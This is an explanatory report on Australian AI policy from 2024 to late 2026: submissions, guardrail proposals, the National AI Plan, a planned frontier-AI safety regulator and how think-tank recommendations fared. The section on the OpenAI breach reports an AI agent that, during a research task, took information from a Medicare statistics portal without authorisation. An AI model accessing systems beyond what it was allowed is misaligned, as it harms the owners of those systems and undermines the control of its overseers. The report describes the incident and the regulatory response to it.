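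The Productivity Commission's warning about local rules is also a weaker argument against an AI act than it seems. The Commission wanted Australia to follow international approaches because the country imports most of its AI and an extra layer of Australian requirements would hurt businesses. But the European Union had already passed an AI act and Canada had one before parliament, so CHOICE could cite the same goal in favour of option 3. An Australian act would still pose the risk the Commission described if its details differed from those of the other acts.

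The Menzies Research Centre's *MRC Submission* (2024) attacked the guardrails, saying they would "crush innovation" and comparing them to banning fast cars because drivers might speed. That comparison would suit a ban on powerful models, but the guardrails would still let developers sell such models after testing them for safety. The *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) from the AIIA, the technology industry's association, was milder and supported clear, risk-based rules that left room for innovation.

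Supporters of an AI Act didn't think it would be enough. CHOICE also wanted a stronger Privacy Act, a ban on unfair trading practices and a digital ombudsman for complaints. The Human Rights Commission called an act "neither a panacea nor a timely solution" and said urgent reforms, like the new deepfake offences, shouldn't wait for it. The commission had reason to worry about delay, since the government had not carried out most of the 38 recommendations in the commission's 2021 report on technology.

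The two bodies also proposed somewhat different commissioners. CHOICE's would enforce the act with civil and criminal penalties and write rules where appropriate. The Human Rights Commission thought enforcement alone was too narrow, and wanted an independent office that would also educate the public and help existing regulators understand AI. Government could set up the advisory part of that office under any of the three options. But penalising a developer that skipped its testing would require a law that applied to developers, and the case for an act was strongest on this point.

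### The institute's later work on AI

The Australia Institute's work on AI in 2026 has centred on the economics of data centres. In July its economist Matt Grudnoff discussed what Australia could learn about regulating data centres from its experience with the gas industry, in *Big Tech promises the world with AI. Australians shouldn’t believe them* (The Point, 2026), a podcast on the institute's news site. The show notes link to an article by Alice Grundy on AI and artists' copyright, one of Guiao's subjects in 2023. In August the institute's chief economist, Greg Jericho, and Blackman (2026) discussed an exemption that would let data centres in Queensland and the Northern Territory run on coal and gas, in *Will the data centre “boom” make us better off?* In his Guardian Australia column that day, Jericho predicted "noisy, energy-hungry datacentres and not much else".

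## What did the government do?

Between January 2024 and November 2026 the government changed course twice. It first planned guardrails for high-risk AI across the economy, then dropped that plan and relied on existing law. It now plans a regulator for the companies that build the most capable models.

### From guardrails to existing law

In its interim response of January 2024, the Australian Government concluded that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". It argued that the speed and scale of AI make some harms irreversible, so penalties imposed afterwards may come too late. It therefore said it would consider mandatory duties for those who develop or deploy AI in "legitimate" but high-risk settings, and specific duties for frontier models.

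The government committed only loosely to mandatory safeguards. In one passage it planned to work out which safeguards were appropriate, and in another whether any were. Meanwhile it relied on voluntary measures. It asked the National AI Centre to write a safety standard with industry, began talks on labelling AI-generated material, and set up a temporary expert group to advise on guardrails.

The department's proposals paper followed in September 2024. In November a Senate committee on adopting AI recommended the strongest of the paper's three legal options, a standalone AI act. The committee wanted the act to define high-risk AI by principles, with a non-exhaustive list of uses, much as the Human Rights Commission had suggested. Senators from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, dissented. They wanted AI policy to protect security and intellectual property without giving up gains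 in jobs and productivity.

The Productivity Commission opposed a new act in 2024 and again in a 2025 inquiry into data and digital technology. Its interim report in August recommended pausing the guardrails until the government had finished checking existing laws for gaps. The Commission treated AI-specific rules as a last resort because badly designed ones could hold back productivity.

The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 largely followed that advice. It dropped the mandatory guardrails and kept existing law as the basis of regulation. A new AI Safety Institute would test frontier models and tell ministers and regulators where the law was falling behind. The Australian Government (2026) gave the institute $29.8 million over four years and said the institute "will not be a regulator".

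That statement comes from the government's reply to the Senate committee, published in March 2026, about 16 months after the committee reported. The government addressed the recommendations in groups and did not say whether it accepted the one for a dedicated act. It described the laws already in force and the work under way to update them.

In July 2026 the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a new Office of AI and a set of Australian Standards for AI. *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) reported that the government promised protection for creatives and clear rules for data centres. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reported that the standards were to be mandatory, and that operators of large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply and pay the full cost of connecting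 to the grid. In March the government had still been working with the states on voluntary principles for data centres. So it had begun to favour binding rules before it learned of the incident that led to the regulator, but those rules concerned electricity, water and copyright, and it turned to the safety of AI models later.

### The OpenAI breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a public website connected with Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as searching websites. OpenAI told the government in September, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The company apologised for the breach and its slow response.

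Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) noted that the information involved in the breach wasn't sensitive personal data. It has since become public. Albanese called the direct implications minor but worried about what a similar breach could do elsewhere.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review with the government's cyber security agencies and the AI Safety Institute. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* describe a non-public model that misbehaved during an internet research task. The reviewers were to assess whether existing offences, penalties and reporting duties were enough to deter such incidents. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It has not released the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according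 to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind the recommendations.

A joint parliamentary committee was also examining AI at the time. In October it advised Albanese to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). That condition would give Australia little power over a company that trains its models elsewhere. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

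### The planned regulator

Albanese chose a broader condition in November. The new rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, wherever it trains its models. Mills lists six duties:

- keep models secure from development through to deployment
- look for serious risks and manage them
- let independent evaluators assess their models
- tell the government "rapidly" about any major incident
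- make their safety and security frameworks public
- keep up with the standards as these change

A dedicated AI safety regulator would enforce these duties and could impose "significant penalties". The AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations but would still not be a regulator. Reportable incidents would include "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions. That wording would probably have covered the June breach, even though the breach did little harm.

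The government is still writing the legislation, which Mills expects in early 2027, and has not said how large the penalties would be. The government defines frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, which leaves a company just behind the leaders unsure whether it is covered. The 2024 proposals paper had suggested computing-power thresholds. The government also has not said how soon counts as "rapidly". The review only asked officials to consider time limits for reporting, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out, and set no rule or start date.

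The proposed changes to criminal law are at an even earlier stage. The reviewers suggested criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit the offence if it developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm, but courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable in a field where methods change every few months.

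Independent evaluation could be the weakest part of the plan. The six duties require companies to submit their models, but none requires a model to pass evaluation before release. The AI Safety Institute's budget, about $7.5 million a year, was set before it had this job. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do the testing.

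In *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White reports the ministers' reasons for going ahead. Tony Burke, the minister for cyber security, wanted companies to report immediately when an AI system "goes rogue". Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, presented independent assessment as a way to make AI safer while leaving room for innovation.

### Was existing law enough?

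The government's case for existing law rests on AI being a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Its harms turn up in fields that already have laws, including privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and workplace safety. Those laws mostly apply whatever tool a person uses, and parliament can amend them where a gap appears. In August 2024, for example, parliament addressed sexual deepfakes by amending the Criminal Code, without needing an AI act. The amendment made clear that the offences for sharing sexual material without consent also cover material made with AI.

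Critics such as CHOICE and the Human Rights Commission had argued in 2024 that separate reforms leave gaps, especially in what developers must do before release. The government had reached a similar view in its interim response, but in its March 2026 reply it didn't explain what had since closed those gaps. The measure in that reply most likely to close them is a proposed digital duty of care, which would make technology companies responsible for preventing a range of online harms. But the government had only committed to legislate it, and it would not obviously help someone rejected by a faulty hiring program.

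Law-by-law reform has also been slow. A 2022 review of the Privacy Act proposed giving people a right to ask how a substantially automated decision about them was made. In March 2026 the government was still considering the proposal. A standalone act might have taken just as long, though, and there is still no bill for the new regulator.

The June breach supports the critics on the narrow point of disclosure. ABC News said it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, and OpenAI took about three months to tell the government. If existing law had clearly required companies to report breaches, the government would hardly need to create such a duty. But the breach is weak evidence for the 2024 guardrails. They relied heavily on testing and certifying systems before they went on the market, so they might not have covered this model, which wasn't public.

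The breach also doesn't show how well existing law handles ordinary high-risk uses. The new duties would not change the National AI Plan's approach to those uses, so an employer that screens job applicants with AI would still be subject only to general laws.

The government's approach resembles the 2023 proposal by McCalman and colleagues, which treated uses of AI separately from frontier models. They also wanted developers to prove safety before release, which the government did not require.

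### What became of the recommendations

Official documents contain no sign that the Australia Institute influenced any of this. The interim response quotes UNICEF, an insurance technology association and a professor, and adapts a diagram from ADM+S, but its main text doesn't mention the Australia Institute. The March 2026 reply names neither the Australia Institute nor Per Capita. Many other groups asked for similar things, so where policy matches a recommendation, it is safe to conclude only that the government came to agree with it.

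| Recommendation | Made by | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure of training data | Australia Institute | Considered in 2024, then dropped |
| Stronger privacy law that names AI | Australia Institute | Partly adopted |
| Payment for creators | Australia Institute | Left open |
| Oversight of industry-funded bodies | Australia Institute | Not taken up |
| Register and moratorium for the most harmful uses | Australia Institute | Not adopted |
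| Economy-wide AI Act | Per Capita | Not adopted; narrower law planned |
| AI Commissioner | Per Capita | Partly adopted, if parliament passes the law |
| Lists of high, medium and low-risk activities | Per Capita | Not adopted |

The government came closest to requiring disclosure of training data in 2024. The interim response included public reporting on "data a model is trained on" among its options, and the guardrails would have required developers to disclose their sources. Both ideas lapsed with the National AI Plan. The Senate committee had also asked for transparency about copyrighted works in training data. The government answered by pointing to talks with creative, media and technology groups about licensing, the copyright status of AI-generated material, and cheaper enforcement, possibly through a small claims forum. Disclosure isn't among those subjects, although creators would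 need it to negotiate licences and bring claims.

Parliament passed the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions affecting people's rights or interests they largely automate, and which kinds of personal information they use in those decisions. A job applicant could learn from such a policy that software screens applications, but not why it rejected theirs. Mills puts the maximum penalty at $50 million for serious and repeated breaches, so the penalty for a single vague privacy policy would probably be far smaller.

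Guiao had asked for limits on the personal data that AI companies could use. The new duty sets no such limits and would not stop a company from training a chatbot on its customers' email. The duty is closer to what the Centre for Responsible Technology asked for before ChatGPT was released. Citing Robodebt, the Centre wanted a named human to answer for every automated decision. The Australian Government is also preparing rules for automated decisions in its own services, as the royal commission into Robodebt recommended. A wider rewrite of the Privacy Act is still in progress, and the Attorney-General wants it to both protect privacy and make AI easier to adopt.

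In October 2025, the government ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would have let developers train AI on copyrighted works without permission or payment. The Productivity Commission had raised the idea. Creators keep whatever rights they had, but the decision doesn't require anyone to start paying them, and those rights may be of little use when a developer copies the work overseas.

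The proposals of 2026 differ. Mills reports that the July announcement drew on advice from the Productivity Commission to monitor copyright for three years, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of mandatory protection. The joint committee's final report, in November, was more decisive. It recommended that creators be paid when their work trains AI models, with an enforcement mechanism and penalties for companies that don't comply, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. That is very close to Guiao's mandate of 2023, and it has support across party lines. The committee's opposition co-chair, Jonno Duniam, had said in October that copyright holders must have control over their material and be compensated for it. But the committee can't make law, and the government has yet to respond.

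The government has announced no special oversight for public bodies that take money from technology companies. The National AI Centre, Guiao's example of such a body, has answered more directly to a minister since it joined the department. That may have reduced the risk of corporate influence, but it does not set a rule for other bodies that accept sponsors. The independent experts that the joint committee suggested placing inside AI companies would monitor the companies' models, not their donations.

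There is also no risk register and no moratorium. According to the interim response, some submissions called for bans on behavioural manipulation, social scoring and large-scale real-time facial recognition. The government then limited its plans to "legitimate" uses, leaving open what to do about other uses. It has since taken up a few harms one at a time, promising to restrict access to "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people, and to online stalking tools that victims can't detect.

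Political deepfakes were one of Guiao's three examples, and a 2024 bill would have required labels on electoral material altered with AI. In March 2026 the government was still waiting for a parliamentary inquiry before deciding on changes to electoral law. A government taskforce found that AI had not interfered with the running of the 2025 federal election and probably hadn't affected trust in the results. These findings are mildly reassuring, but they don't rule out that deepfakes misled some voters.

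The government has taken up more of Per Capita's proposal for an AI Commissioner than of its proposed AI Act. The planned regulator would be a dedicated body with power to impose penalties, as Per Capita wanted, but it would supervise a small group of developers rather than the whole economy. The plan has no tiers, so there would be no lists of high, medium and low-risk activities either. Per Capita had also asked how new rules would treat products already on the market. Albanese's promise to cover every frontier company operating in Australia suggests that their existing models would have to comply, but the government hasn't decided whether a company would be liable for harm done before the law begins.
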